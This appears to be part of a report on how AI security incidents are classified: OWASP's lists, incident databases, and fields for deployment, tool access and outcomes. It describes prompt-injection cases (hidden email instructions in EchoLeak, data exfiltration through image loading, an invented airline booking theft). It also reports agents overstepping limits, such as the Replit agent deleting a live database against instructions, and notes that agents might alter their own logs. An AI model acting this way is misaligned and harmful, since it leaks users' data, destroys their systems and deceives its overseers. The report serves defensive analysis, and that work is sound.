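The booking theft fits all of the top three entries. The thief used prompt injection, the chatbot disclosed sensitive information, and it had excessive agency if it could read bookings that it did not need. A developer checking a product can use all three entries, since each suggests a different precaution. But a coder has to pick one label for the incident, and the choice depends on whether the coder is thinking about the attack, the result or the design.

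OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. More than 100 people contributed, and a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and other bodies reviewed it, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out its ten entries:

- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
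- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust in agents
- rogue agents

The post describes these ten as "not theoretical risks" but names a real example for only six. It gives none for cascading failures, for instance.

This list mixes different kinds of entries too. Goal hijack is something an attacker does, a cascading failure is a way for damage to spread, and a rogue agent can arise without an attacker. The two lists also overlap. If hidden text takes over an agent, the incident is a goal hijack on one list and a prompt injection on the other, so adding the lists' totals would count some incidents twice.

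### The OWASP ranking and the incident data

The language-model list was originally based on expert opinion. For the 2026 edition, two leaders of the OWASP project compared the experts' ranking with public records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. Of these, 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of AI controversies drawn mainly from the news, and the rest are the vulnerability reports mentioned earlier.

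Three language models sorted each record into one of 20 candidate categories or marked it as out of scope. A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 records, which gave an estimate of how often the language models were wrong. A statistical model corrected the counts for those errors, and the corrected counts gave a ranking by frequency, with a range of plausible ranks for each category. The experts' ranking came from a survey of about 29 practitioners.

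The rankings agreed weakly, with a score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a moderate amount. The rankings differed most on five categories.

| Category | Experts' rank | Rank in the records (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
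| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

In a report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that prompt injection ranks low in the records because "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the records can't confirm it, since they would look much the same if prompt injection were less common than experts believe. Testing it would require comparing well-defended systems with poorly defended ones.

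Another possible explanation is that each incident gets only one label. If a model classifies the booking theft as disclosure of sensitive information, the case isn't counted under prompt injection. The study found that its classifier put too many records into a few categories, including disclosure of sensitive information.

According to the study, the experts' ranking is nevertheless "robust". This claim rests on a test of whether four other language models would produce a different ranking based on the records, which they did not do convincingly. The result is evidence that the ranking by frequency doesn't depend much on which model reads the records, but not that the experts were right. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, and three of them appear to be the ones that originally labelled the records, so a newer model might still change the order.

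The records could hardly have moved the final ranking far from the experts' vote in any case, because the vote had a weight of 0.75 and the records 0.25. A reasonable argument for this weighting is that a list meant to warn people should include new threats before they have produced many victims. The study gives memory poisoning and attacks on tool connections as examples. But the weights were a decision about how much to trust each source and did not come from the data.

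A smaller check gave a more worrying result: when the researchers used the same 20 categories to classify 46 agent incidents collected separately by OWASP's group on AI agents, they reproduced only 26% of the original labels. This seems more like a warning than the modest corroboration the study calls it, because about three-quarters of the labels differed on a set that people had chosen specifically as incidents. The sample is small, though, and the 26% alone does not show whether the categories, the models or the original labels were at fault.

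The human labels also have problems. The project's author was the only reviewer and produced all 1,200. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels differed from it in only 553 cases (46%). The reviewer therefore seems to have switched to the models' answer in several hundred cases after seeing it. The study has not been peer reviewed and describes its findings as exploratory.

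OWASP (2026) nonetheless presents the new edition as drawing on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". About 95% of the labelled records are vulnerability reports, which need not involve a victim. A more accurate description would be expert opinion with a modest adjustment for public records.

### Why full coverage proves little

Developers of taxonomies often test them by checking whether every incident fits somewhere. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* divides 53 threats into nine domains, such as misuse, poisoning, privacy and unreliable outputs. Its developer, Hernan Huwyler, used it to classify 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, and all of them fit. Misuse accounted for 81 cases (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%), supply chain for 7 (5%) and the other six domains together for 9.

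Covering all 133 cases does not show that the taxonomy is useful, because a single, very broad category would also cover them. The misuse domain is broad, including prompt injection, deepfakes and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. An airline that learned that 61% of incidents were misuse would not know whether to secure its chatbot, warn its customers about fake calls or write a policy for its staff. Testing how well the 53 narrower threats fit the cases would have been harder and more useful, but the paper gives counts only for the domains.

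One rough measure of how well a scheme distinguishes incidents is how often two chosen at random would fall in the same category. This figure is about 44% for Huwyler's 133 cases and about 22% for the 988 incidents under MIT's seven domains, even though MIT has fewer categories. The comparison is loose because the two sets of incidents differ, but it shows that neither full coverage nor a long list of categories guarantees much detail.

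The paper also contradicts itself about the test. Its methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. Its results section covers less than six months of 2025, ranks misuse first and notes how few cases involved bias. The results section is the better source because it gives numbers.

### Lists of risks and records of events

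The CSET and GMF categories came from working through incidents. MIT's came from documents about what might go wrong, and OWASP's came mostly from experts trying to anticipate attacks. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether schemes based on anticipated risks can be adapted to incidents as an open problem, and the figures above suggest that these schemes fit incidents badly in several places.

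MIT's question about timing hardly distinguishes one incident from another. Of the 988 incidents in the database, 958 (97%) are "post-deployment", because people usually report an incident when a system in use has harmed someone. The question is useful for a list of risks, since a flaw in the training data and a fraud by a user arise at different stages.

Incident reports also seldom capture risks that are not events. MIT's sixth domain, for example, includes governance failure, competition between AI developers and rising inequality, which have no date, no single victim and often no particular AI system. The five largest domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harms together. This low count does not show that those risks are small.

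Classifying by design weakness causes a similar problem. Excessive agency, like any vulnerability, exists whether or not anyone exploits it, so a database that uses that label for both unexploited weaknesses and actual thefts counts two different things.

Some records also describe events that a list of risks was not meant to cover. In the OWASP study, 2,394 of the 6,639 labelled records (36%) were correctly marked out of scope because they did not describe weaknesses in language models. They included biased hiring tools and facial recognition that identified the wrong person. The study is unclear about what happened to these records next. According to one part, the models set them aside, but according to another, the base classifier never used "out of scope" and put every record into some category. If the second account is right, the study's counts include cases that don't belong there.

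A category with no recorded incidents may still be a useful warning, and OWASP would serve developers badly if it waited for victims before mentioning a new attack. Problems arise when someone uses the same list to classify past incidents and treats the number in each category as the size of the risk.

### How a list goes out of date

Categories based on technology go out of date fastest, though even a list of AI methods from before the transformer would have done so gradually. At first, coders use "other" for a few unfamiliar systems. As the new technology spreads, "other" grows until it is the largest category, while the detailed categories describe systems few people still use.

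GMF is meant to avoid this by letting coders add labels as they go, such as "transformer neural network", an example from the paper. This works only for a while, because once most systems use transformers, that label is little more informative than "other" was, and someone has to divide it further. Coding also takes longer when an incident needs new labels. Pittaras and McGregor estimate 20 to 30 minutes for such an incident, against three to five minutes for one that fits existing labels. Recoding old incidents takes additional time.

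OWASP updates its list by publishing new editions. For 2026 it considered 20 candidates, kept the ten existing entries, merged four narrower risks into them and held back six new ones. Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. New editions keep the advice current, but a change in rank may reflect new attacks, new opinions or the new way of combining votes with records, so comparing ranks across editions does not measure how the risks have changed.

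Categories of harm should last longer than categories of technology, because financial loss stays in the same category when a different kind of model causes it. But an engineer can't tell from a harm category which part of the system to fix, and technology categories are meant to help with that.

### Using several schemes together

One response to these weaknesses is to use several taxonomies instead of seeking a single best one. The AI Incident Database hosts CSET's, GMF and MIT's side by side, although none of them covers every incident. Each taxonomy's contributors remain responsible for it. Sidhu and colleagues attribute this policy to the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

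There is a strong case for applying several schemes to the same incident when they cover different facts. For the booking theft, an analyst could use CSET's scheme to record that passengers lost money, GMF to record the technical fault and MIT's causal taxonomy to record that somebody acted on purpose. These records are compatible, and a user can search by whichever one matters.

Classifying by type of risk or harm is weaker when two schemes use the same word for different things. "Malicious actors and misuse" accounts for 29% of the incidents under MIT's domains, while "misuse" accounts for 61% of Huwyler's cases. Much of the gap may come from the dates, since Huwyler's cases are all from 2025. But the definitions also differ, since Huwyler counts prompt injection as misuse, whereas MIT has a separate subdomain for attacks on AI systems.

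Several schemes can also classify two incidents identically even though the AI systems had different access. Suppose thieves use the same trick on two airlines' chatbots and cause the same loss. One chatbot could read only the bookings that the thieves took, while the other could also issue refunds and change flights. MIT's labels and CSET's category of harm would be the same for both incidents, and GMF's entries for goal, technology and technical fault could be too. Yet the second airline came much closer to serious harm and has more to change.

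## Recording how the system was deployed and what it was connected to

To tell the two airlines' chatbots apart, a coder has to record what each one could read and do at the time of the theft. These facts make up the connection facet. The deployment facet covers facts such as who ran the chatbot, who could talk to it, what it was for and how much it did without human approval. For both facets, the coder needs a list of fields, evidence to fill them in, and a rule for when to write "unknown".

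### Where the fields come from

Bieringer and colleagues began with twelve calls in mid-2024, in which they asked specialists for a "wish list" of what an incident report should contain. Their taxonomy divides the resulting fields between linked vulnerability and incident records. The vulnerability record describes the model and its version, its intended use, and the outside data, model weights and code that went into it. The incident record covers the lifecycle stage, the actual use if it differed from the intended one, who had access to which component, and which safeguards were in place. If three airlines buy the same chatbot, someone has to describe it only once. Each airline may have set it up differently, though, so the researchers suggest letting an incident record override details in the vulnerability record.

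In March 2026, ETSI published TS 104 158, "AI Common Incident Expression", a standard that Bieringer and colleagues describe as based on their taxonomy.

The taxonomy does not cover AI agents or systems that contain several models. Pustozerova and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the taxonomy, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent needs. Their list often has two entries for one subject, such as the tools an agent could have used and the tools it did use. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) instead distinguish between what a report should include and what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

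Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, apply similar fields to publicly disclosed events. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. Every record in the registry (AIR) has a source and a supporting quotation.

No published scheme appears to use the three headings of deployment, connection and outcome. AIR comes close, with fields for autonomy, capabilities and consequences, but its list of twelve "attack surfaces" mixes ways of deploying a system ("consumer chatbot", "enterprise assistant") with things a system connects to ("memory store"). The tables below rearrange fields from all these schemes. Most of the tables' rules about evidence are suggestions and don't come from any standard.

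### The deployment fields

| Field | What to record | Evidence that settles it | Enter "unknown" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | The industry or public service that used the system | The operator's line of business | The source names only the developer |
| Operator and users | Who ran the system and who gave it input | A statement by the operator, a contract or terms of service | The source names a product but no customer |
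| Public or internal access | Whether anyone, only customers or only staff could use it | Login requirements and access settings | The source doesn't explain how the person got in |
| Test or live use | Whether real people, data or money depended on it | The operator's account, or proof that the data and accounts were real | A demonstration leaves its setting unclear |
| Lifecycle stage | The stage the system had reached, from inception to retirement | Release notes and deployment records | The source gives no date for the release or the incident |
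| Intended and actual use | What the provider offered the system for, and what it was doing | Instructions and sales material for the intended use; logs or witnesses for the actual use | Evidence for that half is missing |
| Autonomy | What the system could do unapproved by design, and what it did unapproved in the event | Approval settings, and a log of actions and approvals | The source doesn't show whether a person approved the action |

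Bieringer and colleagues' version of the lifecycle field has seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. Like MIT's question about timing, the field seldom distinguishes one reported incident from another. Whether the system was in live use is usually more informative. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

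A test can also affect people outside it. AIR includes a research demonstration in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part. The coder should still enter "test", because the field describes the setting, and record the effect on those users under outcome.

Bieringer and colleagues take a system's intended use from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. One of their examples is a chatbot that answers questions about air fares. If a passenger asks it for legal advice and loses money by following that advice, the actual use differs from the intended use. A coder who recorded only the intended use would make the incident look like a mistake about fares.

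Advertising is poor evidence of autonomy, however. Kumar and colleagues ignore it and code the highest level of independent action that the system showed in the event. They use four levels:

- An assistant responds within an interaction that a user started and has no continuing task of its own.
- An approval-gated copilot has to get explicit confirmation before a consequential action or a new tool connection.
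- A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential actions without approval for each, but within a task that a person gave it. Kumar and colleagues put the Replit agent here.
- A fully autonomous system runs continuously, with no person checking its actions at the time. Their example is Remoteli, a bot that selected and published posts based on text it was monitoring.

Pustozerova and colleagues would also record the level that the design allowed. Suppose an airline requires a clerk to approve any refund above £100, and a fraudster persuades the chatbot to issue fifty refunds of £90. The chatbot issues all fifty without approval, so a coder using AIR's levels would probably call it semi-autonomous, although its design requires approval for larger refunds. Recording both facts shows that the approval rule existed and that the fraudster kept each refund below its threshold.

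It is easy to check whether a person confirmed an action, but the confirmation is weak evidence that they were paying attention. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent that writes code exposing private data, after which a person presses "approve". That counts as human approval even if the person never read the code. A coder classifying the incident can record the click but should not treat it as proof of review.

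Logs may not be enough to establish what an agent did. A log of an agent using a web browser might record only a click at a certain point on the screen, and someone then has to work out whether the "approve" button was there. Pustozerova and colleagues call this difference between raw events and their meaning the "semantic gap", and list it among the unsolved problems for agents.

### The connection fields

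Recording only the level of autonomy would give a misleading picture of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can read a user's email, and researchers showed in 2025 that a message with hidden instructions could make it leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Kumar and colleagues code Copilot as an assistant, their lowest level of autonomy, because it retrieved the message while answering a user's request. The attack was serious because Copilot could read both private data and email from strangers, and the private data could get out.

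| Field | What to record | Evidence that settles it | Enter "unknown" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What the system could read and what it did read | Permission settings and a log of retrieved documents | The source doesn't identify the data |
| Memory | What it kept between sessions and who could alter that | Saved versions, and a log of reads and writes | The source doesn't mention memory |
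| Tools | Which tools it had, with versions, and which it used | Its configuration, and a log of each call and response | The source doesn't say which tools were available |
| Credentials and permissions | Whose account it acted under and what that account could do | Login records and account settings | A log shows the action but not the account |
| Network access | Which outside addresses it could reach, including by loading images or links | Network settings and web-server logs | Nobody has established how data left |
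| Other agents | Which agents gave it instructions or received them | Messages between agents, linked by session identifiers | The source treats several components as one "agent" |
| Suppliers | Where its outside data, model weights and code came from | Model documentation and a list of software components | The operator doesn't name its suppliers |

Much of this evidence exists only if the operator collected it beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging details such as the time, the user or machine identity, the prompt and reply, the model version, retrieved documents, tool calls, and an identifier that links activity across sessions and systems. An airline that kept all of these could fill in most of the table. If it had kept only the conversations, it would know what the thief and the chatbot wrote but might not know which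 account opened the booking database.

The tools field needs separate entries for the tools the system could use and the tools it did use. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. If the second airline's chatbot could issue refunds but the thief took only bookings, the refund tool played no part in the theft. The record should still list it as available, because this kind of access distinguishes the two airlines' incidents.

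Credentials matter because the same action can come from two different faults. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish an agent that acts with a particular user's permissions from one that has its own account. Suppose an airline's assistant reads every booking in the database. If it used a clerk's login, the clerk may have too much access, but if it used its own account, the airline should restrict the assistant. The database request would be the same in both cases, so the airline needs the account name to know which to fix. Ezell and colleagues add that the developer may have supplied the credentials, or the agent may have created an account itself.

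When several agents are involved, the coder should trace the instructions back to their source. An agent may have received a harmful task from a person, another agent, a tool or a document, or the task may have been harmless until another component passed it on incorrectly. If hidden text causes the airline's chatbot to ask a separate refund agent to pay someone, the refund agent's log will show a valid request from a trusted agent, and the hidden text will appear only in the chatbot's log.

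Bieringer and colleagues have separate fields for the suppliers of data, model weights and code, since a weakness can enter through any of them. An airline might fine-tune one company's model on its own emails and run it with free software from a third party. If a malicious file turns up in the software, its other users need a warning, whatever model they run.

### When to write "unknown"

Kumar and colleagues require coders to record safeguards as "unknown" when the source doesn't mention any, and not to infer that there were none. Sources for 390 of AIR's 487 records (80%) don't establish how the safeguards performed, so a coder who treated silence as failure would have recorded many failures without evidence. The same rule should apply to every connection field, with "none" reserved for cases where the source states or shows that something was absent.

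It also helps to distinguish what a source states from what the coder infers, much as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels. For example, a news story might call a product a "customer service bot" without saying who could use it. The coder could reasonably enter "public access, inferred", which a later reader can correct.

The connection facet is hard to fill in from public sources, which cover much less of it than the table might suggest. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) website describes its records as including what the agent "could touch", but Kumar and colleagues report that the tool-access field is "unknown" for all 487 records. They also left the authority and reversibility fields out of their main analysis because too few sources covered them.

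Leaving that kind of column empty probably wastes some information, though. A successful action proves that the system had the access to perform it, so a coder can record at least that much. The Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database, so its entry could be "at least: delete live data". Such an entry gives only the minimum access. An outsider studying the two airlines could enter "at least: read bookings" for both and still miss that one chatbot could also issue refunds. Establishing the full extent of access requires the operator's settings or a statement from someone who has seen them.

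### The same email and two assistants

Suppose an airline tries out two email assistants that run on the same model. One can only read an employee's mailbox and answer questions about it, while the other can also send mail. An attacker sends the employee an email with a hidden instruction to find the latest passenger list and send it to an outside address.

1. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
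2. The assistant retrieves the attacker's message, so the hidden text becomes part of the model's input.
3. The model takes the text for an instruction and finds the passenger list.
4. The read-only assistant has no means of sending the list, so the most it can do is show it to the employee, who already has access to it. The other assistant emails it to the attacker.

| | Read-only assistant | Assistant that can send mail |
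|---|---|---|
| Model and hidden text | Same | Same |
| Attack technique | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| Data it could read | The employee's mailbox | The employee's mailbox |
| Tools | Search mail | Search mail, send mail |
| Consequence | An odd summary | Strangers have the passenger list |

A scheme based on technique would correctly put both events in the same category, because the attacker did the same thing in each. Classifying them by harm would separate them but would not explain the difference. The tools field explains it and suggests a remedy. The airline could stop the second assistant from sending mail, or limit it to certain addresses, without waiting for a model that hidden text can never manipulate.

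Small changes in the connection would again change the result. If the assistant needed approval before sending, the employee might notice the strange address and stop the message, making the event a near miss. If the assistant could email only colleagues, the list would stay inside the airline, but the hidden instruction could travel with the email and reach other employees' assistants. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that malicious instructions can spread between agents through their ordinary channels.

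"Read-only" can also be a misleading description. Some chat windows automatically load an image from any web address the model writes. An attacker can get the model to put stolen text into such an address, and loading the image then sends the text to the attacker's server. Kumar and colleagues count this sort of automatic fetching as an action by the agent if no person chose to make the request. Because an assistant with no sending tool may still be able to leak data this way, the table has a field for network access as well as one for tools.

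The software developer Simon Willison, whom Pustozerova and colleagues cite, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". The assistant that can send mail has all three, and the read-only one lacks the third if its chat window loads nothing from outside. This is a good quick check for data theft, but it does not cover destruction, which needs no external communication, or harm without an attacker. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

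Responders also need to know what the system was connected to, because CoSAI recommends different emergency measures for different designs. If the system has a memory, they should reset it and isolate sessions from each other. If it looks up documents, they should quarantine the suspect source. If it is an agent, they should disable its tools and check that it has no more permissions than it needs. Responders could not tell from the label "prompt injection" alone which of these to do first.

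The consequences depend on the model's behavior as well as its access. If the model had ignored the hidden text, the assistant with the sending tool would have leaked nothing. Wide access isn't necessarily a fault, since an assistant that employees use to answer mail has to be able to send it. Ezell and colleagues reserve the term "excessive tool access" for tools beyond what the task needs. A coder needs to know the intended use to apply this term, which is one reason to record deployment and connection together.

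### Checking a set of tests against the registry

These fields can also show which situations a set of safety tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues tried this with InjecAgent, a well-known benchmark for agents that use tools. Each test places an attacker's instruction in what a tool returns to the agent, such as the text of an email or a web page. The benchmark pairs each of 17 tools with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases.

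Kumar and colleagues matched each tool to the kind of system that would normally use it, and compared the result with AIR's twelve surfaces.

| AIR surface | Matching InjecAgent tools | Cases (tools × 62 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 3 | 186 |
| Browser agent | 7 | 434 |
| Enterprise assistant | 7 | 434 |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 | 0 |

The 1,054 test cases make the coverage look broader than it is, because they repeat the same 62 attacks for every tool. None falls under memory stores, plug-ins, consumer chatbots or multi-agent systems. An airline whose chatbot remembers passengers between visits could run every test and learn nothing about what happens when someone tampers with that memory.

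All 1,054 cases also involve an attacker, whereas AIR contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing something without being asked. To test for these failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the agent's workload, permissions, starting conditions and ability to recover from errors. For example, a tester might give an agent a password that opens both a practice database and the real one, then ask it to clear out the practice database.

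The figure of 92 is too high for a direct comparison with InjecAgent, which tests agents built on language models. Kumar and colleagues classify only 38 of the 92 as cases where a generative system itself took the action. Another 44 involve autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, and in the remaining ten the agent did not act. Still, 38 recorded failures of a kind the benchmark never tests are enough to show a gap.

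The "three of twelve" result also depends on judgement. InjecAgent runs its cases in one general-purpose test environment, so someone classifying them literally would put them all under "agent framework" and count one surface out of twelve. The twelve also include "other", which no benchmark could be expected to cover meaningfully. InjecAgent is meant to test hidden instructions, so its narrow range is a fault only if someone treats a good score as evidence of general safety.

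Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they develop their own method of generating tests, so they have some interest in finding gaps in other people's tests. However, their arithmetic is easy to check, and they don't claim that the number of records for a surface shows how much testing it deserves.

### Confidential details

The most serious objection to recording connections is that operators will not want to publish them. A list of an airline's tools, accounts and permissions would help future thieves. Logs contain customers' messages, and a system prompt may be a trade secret. According to Ezell and colleagues, public accounts of EchoLeak omit the details that would show how and why Copilot followed the hidden text.

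They propose dividing the information between the report and the operator. The report would list the tools and their versions, what each tool could do, and which services it could reach. It would include logs only with the sensitive parts removed. The operator would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. This works for the main connection fields, because an entry such as "could send mail to any address" is useful to other companies and reveals no customer's data.

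Pustozerova and colleagues point out that reporting can itself attract attacks. A criminal might attack a company because the law would then force it to disclose something confidential. Publishing only totals does not fully prevent such disclosures, because someone could file many false reports, subtract them from the totals and learn about a competitor's incident from what remained.

They recommend fixed categories over free text, and categories broad enough that each contains several incidents. That is difficult for any scheme with many facets. AIR has 12 surfaces, 4 levels of autonomy and 8 families of trigger, which makes 384 combinations for 487 records, or little more than one record per combination on average. This isn't a problem for AIR because its sources are public. In a confidential collection of the same size, "airline, public chatbot, refund tool" might identify the company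 immediately. The collection's managers could publish totals for each field separately and keep the combinations for approved researchers, but defenders most want to search by combination.

Aviation's reporting rules suggest that companies will share more if they don't expect punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues cite an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, requires identifying details to be removed and protects the person who reports. AI companies may not respond the same way, because a description of their systems may be worth more to a competitor than an account of a near collision is to another airline.

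### Systems that change while they run

A second difficulty is that an agent's connections may change during an incident. An agent can choose tools as it works, call other agents and write to its own memory. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. An accurate description of the product as sold could therefore omit a connection that contributed to the incident.

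The coder can deal with this by describing the system as it was at a fixed moment. The first harmful action is a sensible choice, with dated notes for any relevant changes before or after it. In the email example, the record would describe what the assistant could access when it sent the passenger list. If the airline removed the sending tool an hour later, that would go in a note. Without a fixed moment, an investigator who looked at the system the next day might record it as read-only.

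This requires evidence from the time of the incident, much of which isn't kept. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents handle money, have access to users' accounts or work with dangerous information, even if nobody has reported a problem.

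The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, though lawmakers have postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Pustozerova and colleagues criticize the requirement for not specifying entries for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. They add that six months may be too short when an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory a little at a time.

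An agent with enough access might alter its own logs, either because an attacker has taken it over or because its developer built it to. Records that the agent cannot write to are better evidence. CoSAI recommends collecting logs from the components around the AI system, such as web servers and databases. If the agent's log shows no access to the passenger list but the database's log shows that the agent read the whole table, the coder should rely on the database's log.

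### Keeping the form short

The two tables have fourteen fields, and several need two entries. Few people will fill in all of them during an emergency. Bieringer and colleagues had already been told that their form was bureaucratic, and Pustozerova and colleagues worry that the administrative burden could itself cause failures. Neither group has settled which fields should be compulsory.

Some of the work only needs to be done once. Bieringer and colleagues suggest importing the description of the model from its existing documentation, and Ezell and colleagues would accept links to archived copies of public manuals. Archived copies matter because a manual may have changed by the time anyone reads the report. A company could also prepare its list of tools and permissions before any incident, and the list would be useful anyway.

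For a first report, six questions would probably be enough:

- Was the system in live use?
- Who could give it input?
- What did it do without a person's approval?
- What could it read?
- What could it change, send or spend?
- Whose account was it using?

Someone at the airline who knows the chatbot could answer these questions in a few minutes, writing "unknown" where necessary, even before finding out whether there had been an attacker. The answers would distinguish the two email assistants from each other, and the two chatbots as well. Questions about memory, other agents and suppliers can wait until an investigator has the logs, unless the first answers suggest that one of them was involved.

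## Recording the outcome that outsiders can observe

The outcome facet records what happened to the airline and its passengers, which the six questions about the chatbot don't cover. An observable outcome is an effect that someone can establish without knowing what the attacker wanted or how the model works internally. For example, if passengers' booking records turn up for sale, the airline can confirm that data got out before it knows whether the thief used hidden text or a stolen password.

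### A working list

The list below is a working one and doesn't come from any single standard.

| Outcome | What counts | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed | Someone received information that they had no right to see | A thief obtains passengers' bookings |
| Data or systems altered or destroyed | Records, files, settings or the model itself changed or disappeared | The chatbot cancels bookings at random |
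| Service interrupted | Authorised users could not use the system | Junk requests freeze the chatbot |
| Unauthorised action taken | The system did something that nobody entitled to approve it had approved | The chatbot sends a refund to a stranger |
| Money lost | A person or organisation ended up poorer | A passenger's bank account is empty |
| Person harmed | Someone's health, liberty, rights or reputation suffered | The chatbot names an innocent passenger as a fraudster |
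| No effect beyond a demonstration | Someone showed that it could happen, without affecting anyone else | A researcher extracts invented bookings |

The first four entries are effects on the system or actions by it. The other two, "money lost" and "person harmed", are harms that may follow. A coder should record the two groups separately, because either can occur without the other. For example, a thief may copy bookings and never use them, and a passenger may lose money on a wrong fare even though nobody has tampered with the system.

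Existing lists tend to cover either effects on the AI system or harm outside it. Kiribuchi and colleagues list eleven impacts of attacks, such as leaked training data, corrupted internal data and wasted computing, but all are effects on the system, and none describes an injured or defrauded person. The OECD's four harms cover what happens outside the system.

Four rules cover most of the difficult cases:

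1. Record every outcome that the evidence supports, not just the worst. Totals by outcome will then exceed the number of incidents, so anyone publishing them should also give the number of incidents.
2. Name the party for each outcome. In the booking theft, passengers lost money to the thief, and the airline may have lost money in compensation.
3. Do not infer one outcome from another. Leaked bookings make fraud possible, but "money lost" stays "unknown" until someone reports a loss.
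4. Keep all the outcomes of one event in one record, with a date for each, even if they occur months apart.

### Observable by whom

The passengers, the airline and the company that supplies its model would each see a different part of the booking theft.

| Observer | What they can usually see | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whatever a victim, company, researcher or court publishes | Anything that all of them keep quiet |
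| The affected passenger | The missing money | That a chatbot had anything to do with it |
| The airline, as deployer | Database logs, refunds and complaints | The same trick at other airlines |
| The model provider | Prompts and replies from many customers, if it keeps them | What happened in the airline's database, and whether anyone lost money |

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm. Automated monitoring doesn't solve this problem. They cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Some harm is spread too thinly for either the provider or the deployer to detect, and is discovered only if the people affected complain.

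Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news stories over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. Such a database will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but it may miss one that quotes slightly high fares to thousands of passengers for a year.

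A record should state who observed each outcome and when, as in "data disclosed, confirmed by the airline, 3 June". Readers can then tell outcomes that anyone could check from those that rest on a company's statement. This also stops later users from changing "none reported" to "none" when they copy the record.

### Realised and demonstrated harm

The last entry in the working list depends on whether harm was realised or only demonstrated, a distinction that news coverage often blurs. Kumar and colleagues treat harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence. They count a proof of concept as demonstrated, even if it works against a product that millions of people use. They code EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability, as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer, although the paper they cite for it has "real-world" in its title.

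They record separately how each event became public, which they call its disclosure class. The two fields are closely related in their registry, AIR.

| Disclosure class | Records | Harm realised | Harm not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an attack or attempt by a real attacker) | 110 | 92 | 18 |
| Safety failure (nobody attacked) | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Responsible disclosure (a researcher or company reported a weakness) | 199 | 2 | 197 |
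| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |
| All | 487 | 184 | 303 |

More than half of the records involve no realised harm, so someone who assumed that every "incident" had a victim would misread them. The type of record usually indicates whether harm occurred, but one field can't replace the other because there are 28 exceptions. Of these, 23 are attacks or failures without realised harm, which were either unsuccessful attempts or near misses. The other five are disclosures or demonstrations that affected real people.

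Those five show how much judgement the rule requires. Two had clear consequences. In one, researchers found that 11,908 exposed credentials still worked, and companies had to revoke or replace keys. In the other, someone used an exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. A third counts as realised because people downloaded something more than 30,000 times and companies used it in their own code, which is evidence of exposure but less obviously of damage. Recording a short description such as "companies replaced their keys" would let readers apply a stricter or looser rule than Kumar and colleagues did.

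A yes-or-no field also can't show uncertainty. When researchers report a weakness in a live product, often nobody knows whether criminals had already found it. AIR would code the case as demonstrated whether or not they had, unless evidence of a victim appeared. The 184 realised cases are therefore best read as the number with documented harm. Adding "unknown" would make this field consistent with AIR's sensible treatment of safeguards.

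### What companies suffered, according to RealHarm

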